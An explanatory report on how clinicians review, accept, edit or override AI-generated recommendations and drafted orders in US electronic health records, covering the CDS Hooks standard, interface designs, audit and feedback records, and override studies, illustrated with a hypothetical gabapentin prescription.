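# Clinician approval of AI recommendations in electronic health records

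## How an AI suggestion becomes a clinical action

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software that clinicians in a clinic or hospital use to keep patient records, write notes, and place orders. Nearly every American hospital has one. ONC's *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, a data brief from the federal office for health information technology, calls adoption "ubiquitous," and the office plans no further formal counts.

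The US government's *Glossary of Selected Terms Related to Health IT* includes decision support in its definition of an electronic health record (EHR). Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations when they are making a decision. For decades it mostly followed rules written by people. AI systems now supply many recommendations too, such as a diagnosis to consider, a reply to a patient's message, or a prescription with every field filled in. At the approval step, a clinician can accept, edit or reject the recommendation, which usually takes effect only once it has been accepted or edited.

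### Orders and signatures

An order is a clinician's instruction to other staff to give a drug, run a blood test or book a scan. Doctors once wrote orders by hand, and someone else had to read the handwriting. With electronic ordering, clinicians enter orders themselves and the software sends them directly to the recipient, according to *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

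A clinician orders a drug and specifies the dose and frequency. A pharmacist checks for allergies and interactions and releases the drug. A nurse then gives it in hospital, or the patient or a carer does at home. Errors occurred in this process before any AI drafted an order. PSNet cites a classic study in which about 90% of inpatient medication errors arose when clinicians wrote orders or staff transcribed them. It also cites a 2013 meta-analysis in which electronic ordering cut the likelihood of a prescribing error by 48% compared with paper. The effect on patient harm is less clear. Usability tests also found that electronic ordering systems still let unsafe orders through and that clinicians could easily bypass the safety steps.

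The law limits who may give such an instruction. CMS (2020), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires staff at participating hospitals to give drugs on the orders of the practitioners responsible for the patient. With narrow exceptions, a practitioner must sign each drug order, and must have authority to write orders under state law and hospital policy. A separate CMS (2020) rule requires practitioners to date, time and authenticate all orders promptly.

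Pharmacists and nurses don't act on a drafted medication order until a clinician signs it. They then treat it as the clinician's own instruction, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Having one person draft a prescription and another sign it is older than AI. DEA's *Manner of issuance of prescriptions* (2011), a federal rule on controlled drugs such as opioids, lets a secretary or agent prepare a prescription for the practitioner's signature. The practitioner is responsible if the prescription does not meet the law's requirements, and the pharmacist who fills it carries a corresponding liability. eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* also divides responsibility for proper prescribing between the practitioner and the pharmacist. An AI-drafted order resembles the secretary's draft, except that a secretary normally writes down what the doctor has decided, while software may fill in a dose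 the doctor never mentioned or propose a drug the doctor had not considered.

### Where recommendations come from

Four kinds of software produce recommendations in an EHR, and they go wrong in different ways.

**Fixed rules** are the oldest kind. Someone writes a condition and a response, and the software gives that response whenever the condition is met. The standard example is the drug interaction alert, which appears when a clinician orders a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes. A pharmacist can read the rule and see exactly why the alert appeared. But the alert also appears in the many cases where the match does not matter for the patient. This causes alert fatigue, a decline in attention after many alerts of little use. According to PSNet, alert fatigue leads users to ignore even critical warnings.

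**Predictive models** learn patterns from past records. ASTP (2025), a data brief from the same federal office under another name, defines predictive AI as the use of statistical analysis and machine learning to classify individuals or give them a risk score. A typical example is a deterioration score, which uses a ward patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the chance that the patient will soon become critically ill. If the score passes a threshold, a nurse or doctor sees a warning. Staff can use the score to decide which patients to check, but it usually doesn't indicate what to do for them. Staff may also find the score hard to question, because it comes without an explanation.

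**Language models** draft text such as the visit notes, discharge summaries and patient replies listed in *AI for Clinicians*, a product page from Epic, the leading US vendor of hospital records. At Washington University in St. Louis and its partner health system BJC, the software drafts an answer to a patient's message using the message and relevant parts of the record. A member of the care team reviews, edits or discards the draft, and the university states that the AI never sends a message to a patient directly. The risk is that errors in a draft read as smoothly as the rest of it.

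**Agents** carry out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as the EHR. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies. It counted a system only if it performed a multistep task and also had at least one mechanism such as planning, tool use, memory across steps or revision in response to feedback. Most of the evidence in the review came from public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert panels.

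*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, an agent that clinicians already use. Hyperscribe transcribes a visit, picks out the instructions in the transcript and turns them into structured commands that update the chart. It runs in the record system of Canvas Medical, which employs several of the researchers, including the lead author.

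These kinds of suggestion overlap. For example, a language model may draft an order, and a fixed rule may then raise an alert about it. Software outside the EHR can also supply recommendations, for instance through the CDS Hooks standard.

### One prescription, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman with poor kidney function has burning pain in her feet. Her doctor is using an ambient scribe, software that records the conversation and drafts the note. The doctor suggests gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, but does not say how often to take it. The patient says her sister takes it three times a day.

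The software first turns sound into text and identifies who said what. It can get a drug name wrong or attribute a remark to the wrong person. Shah and colleagues analysed 107 pieces of feedback from clinicians using Hyperscribe, and eight concerned speaker errors. One clinician found the history nearly perfect, except that the software had recorded the father's psychiatric problems as the patient's. Clinicians who reviewed test cases also found doctors' personal anecdotes recorded as patient history. After the developers changed the model's instructions and switched speech-to-text suppliers, such complaints fell sharply. In the invented visit, the software could record the sister's regimen as the patient's.

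The software then writes a draft, separating decisions from talk and filling in the fields that nobody mentioned aloud. In this example, it writes gabapentin, 300 mg, three times a day. Failures at this stage were the most common theme in the Hyperscribe feedback, with 42 of the 107 entries, and they included treatment plans a single sentence long. These are counts of comments, so they don't show the error rate per visit. Omissions are a particular problem for an approval step because, if the doctor also asked for a blood test and the software missed it, there is no line on the screen to reject.

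The draft must then correspond to something the hospital can order. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic*, a user guide to one such scribe, describes two arrangements. In the simpler one, the clinician copies the suggested text, or uses it as search terms, and finds the right order in the EHR. With fuller integration, the scribe sends its suggestion to the EHR, which matches it to the available options. This saves a search but also removes a step where the clinician had to pick the item. If the catalogue holds several strengths or forms of a drug, a near match can put the wrong one in the queue. Microsoft describes the suggestions as "memory aids", though one may become an order in a click or two.

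The doctor then reads the draft. Epic's equivalent feature queues orders for the clinician to "verify, edit as needed, and sign". She notices the frequency, remembers that the body clears gabapentin through the kidneys, and changes the dose from three times a day to once a day. The approval step works here only because she reads the line, knows the drug and remembers the kidney result. At the end of a long clinic, with a queue of drafts that all look reasonable, she might have signed it unchanged. This lapse is usually called automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. A clinician can also edit a correct dose into a wrong one.

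The clinician signs the order. Around this point, a rule-based check may warn her about the patient's kidneys if the hospital has turned that rule on, but the warning helps only if she still reads such alerts. The order then goes to a pharmacist, who can catch a dangerous dose or an allergy. But the pharmacist wasn't in the room, so if the scribe wrote down the wrong drug at an ordinary dose, the prescription would look normal.

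### What people mean by approval

The word covers at least four acts, and they commit the clinician to different things.

A clinician acknowledges an alert by closing it, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list. The click shows that the alert appeared and that someone dismissed it. Often it records an override, which means the clinician decided not to follow the recommendation and the original order goes ahead.

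A clinician accepts a suggestion by making it part of their own work, for example by adding a proposed diagnosis to the chart or keeping a drafted paragraph in a note. This doesn't necessarily affect the patient right away. But once a clinician sends a drafted message, the patient may act on it even though the record contains no order.

Signing a drafted order authorises treatment or a test, and the legal duties described above attach to it.

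In after-the-fact review, care begins before the clinician checks it. Hospitals already work this way under standing orders, which let staff begin specified care without waiting for an individual instruction. Under CMS guidance, the responsible practitioner must still authenticate the order, but the timing of the paperwork should not delay an emergency response or other necessary care. The 2020 rules also let staff give influenza and pneumococcal vaccines without an individually signed order, provided they follow a physician-approved hospital policy and first check for contraindications.

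So American hospitals have long allowed some care to begin before a clinician signs the order. This was tolerable because the standing orders themselves were approved in advance. Under the CMS rules, the medical staff and the nursing and pharmacy leadership must review a standing order before anyone uses it, show that it fits evidence-based guidelines, and re-examine it regularly. A committee that can read a whole protocol cannot read in advance every order a language model might write, so it would have to rely on tests and samples.

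A common vocabulary classifies these arrangements by the human's role. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), places a human "in the loop" when a person approves before action, "on the loop" when AI acts while a person supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when nobody reviews the action. The scheme is useful but coarse, since dismissing an alert and carefully editing a prescription both count as "in the loop". AMIA also cautions that a human "check" is not enough.

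### How common AI in the record has become

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) provides the best recent US figures, based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to a 2025 survey. Of these hospitals, 81% used AI in some form, 66% had AI integrated with the EHR, and 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces new text. A year earlier, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported a figure of 31.5% for generative AI.

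Ambient documentation was the most common use, at 73% of hospitals, followed by risk prediction for inpatients at 70%. Uses closer to a treatment decision were less common, though 54% of hospitals reported AI for clinical decision support and 41% for recommending treatments. Forty-two percent used it to draft messages to patients. A hospital counts as a user even if only one department has the tool, so these percentages don't measure the share of orders or notes that involve AI.

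ASTP reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with the EHR in 2024, while Richwine and colleagues reported 57% for 2025. A change in how the survey worded the question seems a more likely cause of the drop than hospitals switching their models off.

Physicians report using AI less for the tasks that most resemble a recommendation. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% used at least one AI application in their practice. (The association's headline figure of 81% includes physicians unsure which tools their practice offers.) The most common use was summarizing medical research, at 39%, compared with 19% for drafting replies to patients and 17% for help with diagnosis. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that by November 2026, more than half of physicians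 in a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, said they used AI daily.

Much of clinicians' use of AI involves no approval step. When a doctor reads an AI summary of the literature and then writes her own order, the EHR has no acceptance to record. The same is true of AI summaries of the patient's chart, which clinicians using Epic software were opening more than 16 million times a month in early 2026. A chart summary that leaves out an allergy can influence a prescription just as an incorrect AI draft can.

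### Three views of the approval step

Some argue that clinician approval should be the main safeguard because the clinician knows the patient, has the legal authority to act, and can stop a bad recommendation before it does harm.

A second view is that safety has to come largely from testing, design and limits on what the AI may do, rather than from clinician approval. People who review a stream of mostly sound suggestions under time pressure will miss some of the bad ones.

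Others see case-by-case approval as temporary. As evidence builds up for a particular task, they would let AI act without prior approval while people monitor the results, check samples and step in when needed.

These views differ on four questions. Do clinicians catch wrong recommendations? Do they act on right ones, and do patients benefit when they do? Can the record of what clinicians accepted and rejected be used to correct the AI? Who is responsible when an approved recommendation harms a patient: the clinician who signed, the hospital that installed the software or the company that built it?

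## How the record system shows a suggestion and takes the answer

In the gabapentin case above, the doctor noticed the dose herself. If she had missed it and clicked to sign the order as drafted, a separate program that checks doses against kidney function could still have warned her, provided the EHR sent it a request. HL7, which publishes the main standards for exchanging health data, defines the messages between the two programs in its *CDS Hooks* standard. The standard calls the EHR the "client" and the outside program the "service".

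The service can run a fixed rule, a predictive model or a language model. The messages have the same form in each case, so the clinician may not be able to tell which one produced the advice.

The published version of CDS Hooks is 2.0.1, which HL7 classes as a standard for trial use. Version 3.0 is close to publication. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026), a build report dated 24 November, labels version 3.0 "normative", HL7's term for text it regards as settled. HL7's *Change Log* describes only a few additions.

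### What the EHR sends

A hook is an event that triggers a request for advice, such as opening a patient's chart or picking a drug from the order list. The kidney check would use the `order-sign` hook. HL7's *Order Sign* says this hook fires when a clinician is ready to sign, as one of the last events before an order stops being a draft. By then the order has its dose, quantity and route, which a dose check needs.

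The EHR's request identifies the hook, the clinician, the patient and usually the visit, and includes the unsigned orders from the session. Each request has a unique number, so the service can tell apart two prescriptions written one after the other.

The draft orders contain nothing about the patient's kidneys, so the service's developer lists in advance the other data the service needs, such as the latest creatinine, a blood test used to estimate kidney function. The EHR may send all, some or none of this data. It can also give the service temporary access to look up the rest, but only in records the clinician may see. If the service still can't get the data it needs, HL7 requires it to return an error.

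A working EHR may support only part of this. athenahealth's *athenaOne CDS Hooks Integration Guide* (2024, last revised May 2025) describes an early test version of the company's implementation, which could send demographics, diagnoses, the problem list and vital signs with the request, but not laboratory results. The company advised developers to collect any other data through its ordinary data connections, preferably the night before the visit. A kidney service that relied on this overnight collection would miss a blood test from the morning of the visit.

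The test version also supported only one hook, which fires when a clinician first adds an order but not when she edits it. If she added gabapentin at a safe dose and then raised the dose, the service would not check the change.

The clinician has to wait for the answer, so HL7 suggests that services respond in about half a second. athenahealth asked for one second or less and stopped waiting after ten. When a service failed or answered too late, an error message appeared only if the doctor already had the advice panel open. With the panel closed, the doctor could not tell whether the check had found no problems or had failed. Because of the time limit, a language model that takes half a minute to read a long chart would have to read it before the doctor goes to sign.

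### What comes back

The service replies with one or more cards, or with an empty list if it has no advice. A card is a short message that the EHR can display, often with buttons. For the gabapentin order, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| `summary` | Gabapentin 900 mg a day is above the usual limit for this kidney function |
| `detail` | Estimated clearance 24 mL/min, the date of the blood test, and the dosing table |
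| `indicator` | `warning` |
| `source` | Hospital kidney-dosing service |
| `suggestions` | "Change to 300 mg once a day" (marked as recommended); "Remove this order" |
| `selectionBehavior` | `at-most-one` |
| `overrideReasons` | "Specialist advised this dose"; "Kidney result is out of date"; "Patient already tolerates this dose" |

The summary must be one sentence of under 140 characters. On a card that isn't urgent, the EHR may hide the detail behind a link. That detail includes the date of the blood test, which the doctor needs to judge whether the warning still applies.

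The `indicator` gives the urgency as `info`, `warning` or `critical`. Early drafts of the standard called the top level "hard-stop", and HL7 changed the name for version 1.0. An EHR may use the level to sort or colour the cards, but no level requires it to hold up the order.

Each suggestion is a proposed change, which the EHR might show as a button. It contains one or more actions, each of which creates, updates or deletes an item in the record when the doctor chooses the suggestion. "Change to 300 mg once a day" contains a single update. HL7 requires an update to include the whole replacement order, not only the line that changes, so a faulty service could also alter the number of refills when the button mentions only the dose. Each action has its own description, but the EHR doesn't have to display it. To save space, athenahealth recommended that developers leave descriptions blank and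 put the information in the button's label.

A doctor who accepts a suggestion accepts every action in it. If the developer had put a repeat kidney test in the same suggestion as the dose change, the doctor could not use that button to accept only one of them.

HL7 lists dangerous suggestions from a service as a risk. It calls on hospitals and EHR vendors to vet each service before any clinician is involved, and says they should keep a list of the services they allow. HL7 does not specify what an EHR should do when several services respond to the same order with overlapping or conflicting advice.

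### The doctor's answer

The doctor can accept a suggestion, dismiss the card with or without a reason, or leave it alone. If she accepts or dismisses it, the EHR can send a feedback message to the service. The two versions of the message would look like this:

| Field | She accepts the dose change | She overrides the warning |
|---|---|---|
| `card` | Identifier of the gabapentin card | Identifier of the gabapentin card |
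| `outcome` | `accepted` | `overridden` |
| `acceptedSuggestions` | Identifier of "Change to 300 mg once a day" | (absent) |
| `overrideReason` | (absent) | "Specialist advised this dose", plus a comment if she typed one |
| `outcomeTimestamp` | Date and time of the click | Date and time of the click |

If the clinician ignores the card, the EHR sends no feedback message, partly because she may come back to the card later. When she does respond, the message doesn't include the order she finally signs.

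Feedback is optional for services, and HL7 recommends but does not require that EHRs be able to send it. An earlier design had a similar channel, which HL7 removed from version 1.0 until developers had more experience with it. Version 2.0 introduced the current feedback message. The draft of version 3.0 keeps the same two outcomes, according to HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*.

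### Changes that need no click

Version 2.0 also added system actions. These have the same form as the actions behind buttons, so they can create, update or delete something in the record. The service returns them alongside the cards, and the clinician gets no button to press. In the current specification, the service only proposes the change, and "The CDS Client decides whether to auto-apply actions." The client is the EHR, so in practice the people who build and configure it decide.

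An EHR can apply the change without asking anyone or discard it. The specification doesn't prohibit asking the clinician first, but that would make the system action an ordinary suggestion.

HL7 sets no clinical limit on what a system action may change. Its sample updates an order for an MRI scan, but a kidney-dosing service could also propose a system action that changes gabapentin from three times a day to once a day. If the EHR applied that change just as the doctor was signing, and neither marked it nor made her look again, she would give the legally required signature to an order that had changed since she read it. The change would be a good one in this case, but if the kidney result in the chart were wrong, the same mechanism could cut a dose that the patient needed.

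The best-documented use of system actions is administrative. HL7's *Da Vinci* guide on coverage requirements covers services that tell clinicians what a patient's insurance requires. These services must return coverage information as a system action when staff book an appointment, sign an order or dispatch one. HL7's *FHIR 37484*, a change request for that guide, says the information "should be auto-applied without user intervention". Adding an insurance note to an order is much less risky than adding a new dose, and few doctors would want to approve every note. But both would arrive in the same kind of message, so the EHR needs its own rules to separate them. athenahealth avoided the problem in its test version by not supporting system actions.

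The feedback message also doesn't cover system actions, because it has to identify a card. If an EHR applies a system action automatically, the service receives no "accepted" or "overridden" response.

A service can also mark a link for the EHR to open immediately, without a click from the clinician. The clinician may then never see the card, and HL7 makes the service responsible for showing the card's advice inside the linked app. HL7 leaves it to the EHR whether to open the link automatically.

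So the standard does not guarantee case-by-case approval. A hospital that wants a clinician to click before every clinical change has to make sure its EHR requires this, and should check again when the vendor adds support for system actions.

### What each interface demands

HL7 also leaves the display of cards to the EHR. *CDSHooks order-sign*, documentation from Redox, a company that connects health software, describes a pop-up window or a separate frame as typical. athenahealth uses a panel at the side of the screen. The same gabapentin warning could therefore reach the doctor in quite different ways, and she would have to respond to each differently.

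| Interface | What the clinician must do | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | Respond before carrying on | Closing it out of habit |
| Passive card | Notice it and decide to read it | Never looking at it |
| Hard stop | Change the order or obtain an exception | Delay to a patient whose order was right |
| Mandatory reason | Choose a reason before dismissing the advice | Choosing any reason that clears the screen |
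| Pre-ticked order | Untick whatever the patient shouldn't have | Signing an item nobody chose |
| One-click acceptance of several items | Read every item before the click | Letting a wrong item through with the right ones |

An interruptive alert makes sure that the warning at least appears in front of the doctor. But each needless interruption adds to alert fatigue.

A passive card demands less of the doctor's attention but is easier to miss. In athenahealth's design, the panel opens automatically when the first cards arrive. Once the doctor has opened or closed it by hand, later cards no longer open it. Critical cards appear at the top with a red bar and warnings have an orange one, but the doctor can't see either while the panel is closed. Some systems combine passive display with interruptions. Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, uses a traffic-light display that interrupts only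 for the most serious concerns.

A hard stop prevents the clinician from placing an order as written. CDS Hooks has no message that can force one, so the EHR has to build it. Hard stops suit the few orders that are almost never right. One would be a poor choice for gabapentin, because a specialist may have chosen the higher dose on purpose, and the patient would have to wait while the doctor looked for someone to lift the block.

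Asking for a reason is a milder form of friction. HL7 allows a clinician to dismiss a card without giving one, and lets the EHR add its own reasons and a comment box. athenahealth requires the doctor to pick a reason before the card will close if the service supplies a list. The test version added no reasons of its own and had no comment box. A doctor who disagreed because the patient was about to start dialysis, a reason the developer hadn't thought to list, would have to choose a false reason or leave the card open.

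If the box beside a suggestion starts ticked rather than empty, the patient gets the drug or test even when the doctor doesn't read the suggestion. In CDS Hooks, a service can flag a suggestion as recommended, and the EHR may then highlight or pre-select it. The validation rules in HL7 (2026) allow at most one flag when the clinician can choose only one suggestion. When she can choose any number, the service may flag several, and an EHR could present a whole list of orders already ticked. athenahealth did not support the flag.

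When a card allows only one choice, athenahealth shows each suggestion as a link, and a single click applies it and removes the card. When a card allows several, the doctor ticks boxes and then presses "Apply". A single link may contain several actions, so the number of clicks can mislead doctors about how much they are approving. In a sample from the company's guide, one click deletes a laboratory order and creates a different one, for a complete blood count.

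In athenahealth's version, an accepted order enters the visit as a draft that the doctor still has to sign, and the audit log lists the change under her username. The EHR couldn't take a dose or frequency from the suggestion, so she had to fill in any that weren't set by default. It also didn't support updates, so the "Change to 300 mg once a day" button would have produced an error message. These limitations made the tool less convenient but left the doctor with more of the prescription to think about.

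Because of these differences, how often clinicians accept a service's advice depends on how the advice is displayed as well as on its quality. A hospital that buys a well-tested service but displays its advice differently can't assume that its own clinicians will respond the same way.

### Orders drafted from conversation

A card at `order-sign` comments on an order that already exists. Software that listens to the visit starts earlier, and proposes the order itself.

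In Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a dot appears beside the Orders tab when the software has picked out a possible order from the recording, such as a drug, vaccine, laboratory test, scan, referral or follow-up appointment. Each suggestion is a numbered line of text that the clinician can edit. Microsoft describes the edit as a reminder for later, and no one can create an order in that tab. So correcting "three times a day" to "once a day" there does not by itself put a corrected prescription in the record.

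Without the fuller integration described earlier, the clinician has to open the tab, read each line, and then find and complete the order in the EHR herself. She can reject a suggestion by taking no action.

With integration, the clinician still has to pick the correct match on a separate EHR screen. Microsoft tells clinicians to follow their organisation's guidelines for completing the order, so each organisation decides the final steps, including how much checking to require.

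The clinician's part begins during the conversation. Microsoft asks clinicians to speak clearly and "with intent to place an order". A doctor who thinks aloud about a scan, or mentions a drug she has decided against, gives the software more to misinterpret.

Epic's Ergo Visit makes drafting part of a redesign of the whole outpatient appointment. On 3 August 2026, four family and internal medicine clinicians at Ochsner Health, a Louisiana health system, became the first to use it in the clinic. Ochsner moved a planned software upgrade forward by three weeks so they could start. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) also reported that five physicians in Epic's Garden Plot collaborative were using it.

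Before the visit, the clinician can ask Art, Epic's AI assistant for clinicians, to summarize the patient's record. Each point in the summary links to the note it came from, so she can check the important ones, but the links won't show her what the summary left out. During the visit, Art listens, brings up parts of the chart it predicts she will want, and drafts the note.

Epic describes a visit in which Amanda Martin, a physician assistant at Ochsner, saw a patient recovering from open-heart surgery. She spent the first fifteen minutes examining the incisions, photographing them for the surgeon and talking about diet. Art drafted orders for the ointments and medications she had discussed with the patient, and had the notes ready for her to review.

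Martin still had to read those drafts before they could take effect. When Epic released AI Charting, the order-drafting feature in Art, in February 2026, it told Healthcare Dive that clinicians must review draft notes and suggested orders before anyone places the orders. Before signing, the clinician has to check that the software transcribed each drug's name correctly, that the dose and frequency suit the patient, and that no order is missing. This review is easiest when the clinician has just made the decision and only has to check the draft against it, as seems to have happened here. It is harder when the software has added something she never mentioned.

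Epic and clinicians it chose to quote gave these accounts after a short period of use. The accounts include no figures for how many drafted orders were wrong or how many the clinicians changed.

Ergo Visit also offers advice that goes beyond what the clinician has said. A feature named Best Care Choices for My Patient draws on Cosmos, Epic's database of 320 million patient records with names and other identifiers removed. It compares the patient with medically and demographically similar people and shows whether another diagnosis is more common with the same symptoms, which treatments those people received, and how they fared. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said that some of the 60 organisations using the feature early had found that the most common drug was not always the best one for a certain type of patient.

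Like an AI chart summary, such a comparison can change a prescription without anyone having to approve the comparison itself. If the doctor changes her mind after reading it and tells the patient about the new drug, Art may also draft that order, and the draft will match what she said. Her signature then confirms that the software recorded her decision correctly, but not that the comparison behind it was right.

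## What is recorded when a clinician accepts or rejects

Suppose the doctor in the gabapentin case had left the dose at 300 mg three times a day, dismissed the kidney warning and signed the order, and three weeks later the patient was drowsy and had fallen. The hospital would want to find out where the dose came from and why the doctor went ahead despite the warning.

The feedback record holds the AI's advice and the doctor's response to it. The audit log is the EHR's automatic record of who opened, changed or signed what, and when. Some systems also keep provenance data, which describes how an entry was created, including any software that drafted it.

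| Record | What it might contain here | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback record | `overridden`, "Specialist advised this dose", 10:42 | Someone dismissed this warning at this time and gave this reason | Whether the reason was true, or what the doctor finally signed |
| Audit log | The doctor's account opened the chart at 10:31 and signed the order at 10:42 | Which account signed, and the sequence of events | Whether she read the warning, or who first proposed the dose |
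| Provenance data | Drafted by scribe software, signed by the doctor | Software wrote the first version | Whether she would have chosen the same dose without it |

The feedback message goes to whoever runs the kidney-dosing service, the audit log stays in the EHR, and the scribe's vendor may hold the original draft. To reconstruct one prescription, the hospital has to get all three records and match them by patient, order and time.

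### What the feedback record leaves out

HL7's feedback message omits ignored cards and automatic changes. It labels other responses only as `accepted` or `overridden`, which can hide what the doctor did. If she accepts "Change to 300 mg once a day" and then edits the order to twice a day before signing, the service receives `accepted`. If she dismisses the card and types the lower dose herself, the service receives `overridden`, even though she followed the advice.

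The message also doesn't show how long she spent reading. It contains the time of her click, and the service records when it sent the card. But the panel may have been closed for most of the time between the two, or she may have been talking to the patient.

Orders that a scribe drafts from conversation don't arrive as CDS Hooks cards, so this message doesn't cover them. For those orders, the hospital depends on whatever records the scribe's vendor and the EHR keep.

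Strickland (2021), in *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, a post on a public forum for people who work with HL7's standards, pointed out that a service receives only the identifier of the suggestion the clinician accepted. If a service suggests a broad category of illness and leaves the clinician to pick the specific diagnosis, it receives no record of which diagnosis she picked. Strickland proposed an optional field for codes describing what the clinician did.

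In the only reply, Isaac Vetter argued that a service may interrupt a clinician because it offers something valuable in return, and he doubted that a vague suggestion she has to finish herself is valuable enough. The thread ended without a decision. HL7 has not added the field since, and the current version still returns only the identifier.

Vetter's objection is reasonable for broad diagnostic categories, but the gap also affects precise suggestions, such as the gabapentin dose. A hospital can fill this gap itself by saving each suggestion and comparing it with the order the clinician signed.

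### Who wrote the order

Audit logs exist mainly for security. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposed federal rule, notes that they may help identify fraud and abuse and support civil and criminal investigations. They are also useful for establishing the order of events. If the log shows that the doctor opened the laboratory results at 10:38 and signed at 10:42, she had the kidney result on her screen before signing, though the log doesn't show whether she looked at it. If she never opened the results, she may still have remembered them or read the figure on the warning card.

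An audit log is less reliable for identifying who authored a change. athenahealth's log, for example, records an accepted suggestion under the doctor's username. Someone reading only that log would conclude that the doctor made the change herself, which is legally correct but leaves out the AI's role.

Provenance data can supply the missing part. FHIR, HL7's format for exchanging health records, has a standard entry for it that can list both software and people as contributors. For the gabapentin order, the entry could show that the scribe drafted it and the doctor signed it. An auditor would also want the software version, because a vendor may change the model from month to month. The hospital would also need to keep the draft as the doctor first saw it, so that an auditor could tell whether she changed the dose.

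Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, used a simple label of this kind to study an alert in Epic's software. A drug order was labeled "from BPA" (Best Practice Advisory, Epic's name for such an alert) if the doctor placed it inside the alert, and "same drug, route, and form" if the doctor ordered a matching drug through the normal ordering process. The researchers could therefore count orders that agreed with the advice even when the doctor had not used the alert's own buttons. But they couldn't tell from the second label whether the alert had prompted the order or the doctor had already planned it.

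Nor would any such label show that a doctor had read an AI summary of the chart before typing the order herself.

### What an override reason means

Samal and colleagues studied an alert that was based on fixed rules rather than AI but gave doctors much the same task as an AI-drafted order does. It covered patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics between February 2021 and February 2022. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart. It proposed a drug and a blood test, with both orders already ticked, and offered an optional electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. Doctors had to accept the alert, defer it to the next visit, or override it and pick a reason from a list.

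The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it in 59.6% of cases and deferred it in 14.6%.

| Response | Firings | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| Override: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 22.7% |
| Override: will review chart | 188 | 15.1% |
| Override: will discuss with patient | 179 | 14.4% |
| Override: other | 81 | 6.5% |
| Override: will order different dose | 11 | 0.9% |
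| Deferral: remind me next visit | 182 | 14.6% |

The three most common reasons account for 650 of the 742 overrides, or 88%. In each, the doctor states what she intends to do next rather than disagreeing with the advice, and the click doesn't show whether she did it.

Samal and colleagues take these answers as a sign that doctors read and understood the recommendation and had sound clinical reasons to wait. This is plausible because a single high reading in the clinic often does call for another one. But a doctor who hadn't read the alert and just wanted to get into the chart could have picked the same reasons. If the record usually shows a second blood pressure reading later in the visit, that would suggest doctors meant the reasons they picked.

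Deferral was easier still because it required no explanation. In 18 of the 182 deferrals, the doctor deferred the alert again at the next visit, and sometimes over several visits. The researchers thought doctors might have found the advice useful but lacked time for it, and that some may have used the button as a workaround.

Doctors also typed 98 comments, often giving more detail than the list allowed. Two members of the research team independently sorted the comments by whether the alert had delivered the right information to the right person, in the right form and at the right time.

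Some comments point to a fault the hospital could fix. One doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning the patient had once had dangerous swelling from the recommended class of drug. The alert was supposed to recommend a different class for patients with a documented allergy, so the reaction was probably missing from the field the rule checked. Another doctor wrote "Does not have CKD". If that was right, the rule had misclassified the patient. Other doctors replied that they weren't the patient's primary care physician, or that a specialist was managing the blood pressure.

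Other override comments don't show that the doctor disagreed with the advice. A few doctors who wrote "done" or "already discussed" were recorded as overriding advice they agreed with. One typed only "x". Another complained in capitals about an alert that stopped them from starting a visit, which is a fair criticism of the timing but not evidence about the drug.

Acceptance was just as ambiguous, because clicking "accept" only put the proposed orders in a basket, where the doctor could sign them, save them for later or cancel them. Doctors placed the blood test in the basket 28.2% of the times the alert fired and signed 32.5% of those orders, so about one firing in eleven led to a test signed from within the alert. They signed 33% of the orders they had placed to start an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug, 12% of those to change the dose of one, and none of those for a specialist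 consultation. If the feedback record had included only the first click, all of these orders would have counted as accepted.

Some of the doctors who rejected the alert seem to have followed its advice anyway. Across the trial, doctors who could see the alert signed orders in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who couldn't. Doctors placed many of those orders outside the alert, so a hospital that judged this alert by its 59.6% override rate would have underestimated its effect.

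An override rate therefore can't measure the quality of the advice, and it is even less suited to judging the doctor. The recorded reasons for overrides are more useful for deciding what to investigate, particularly when doctors can type their own. The same ambiguity makes overrides hard to use as training data for AI.

### What US rules require

Hospitals rely on federally certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the certification rules influence which records of clinicians' responses exist. The current requirements for decision support are in ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024). Certified software must let users give feedback on an intervention, the rule's word for a recommendation or alert, and let the hospital export the results in a machine-readable form. The export has to include the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any feedback.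 HL7's message has no field for the user or the location, so the export is better for comparing clinicians or clinics.

The feedback requirement applies only to what the rule calls evidence-based interventions, and HTI-1 puts AI in a separate category, predictive interventions. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), that category covers technology that derives relationships from training or example data and uses them to produce outputs such as predictions, classifications or recommendations. The definition applies regardless of how risky the use is. A kidney warning built on a published dosing table is evidence-based, so the hospital must be able to export the doctor's response to it. The requirement doesn't cover a language model that proposes the dose, because the model counts as predictive. A vendor can record the same data for AI but doesn't have to for certification.

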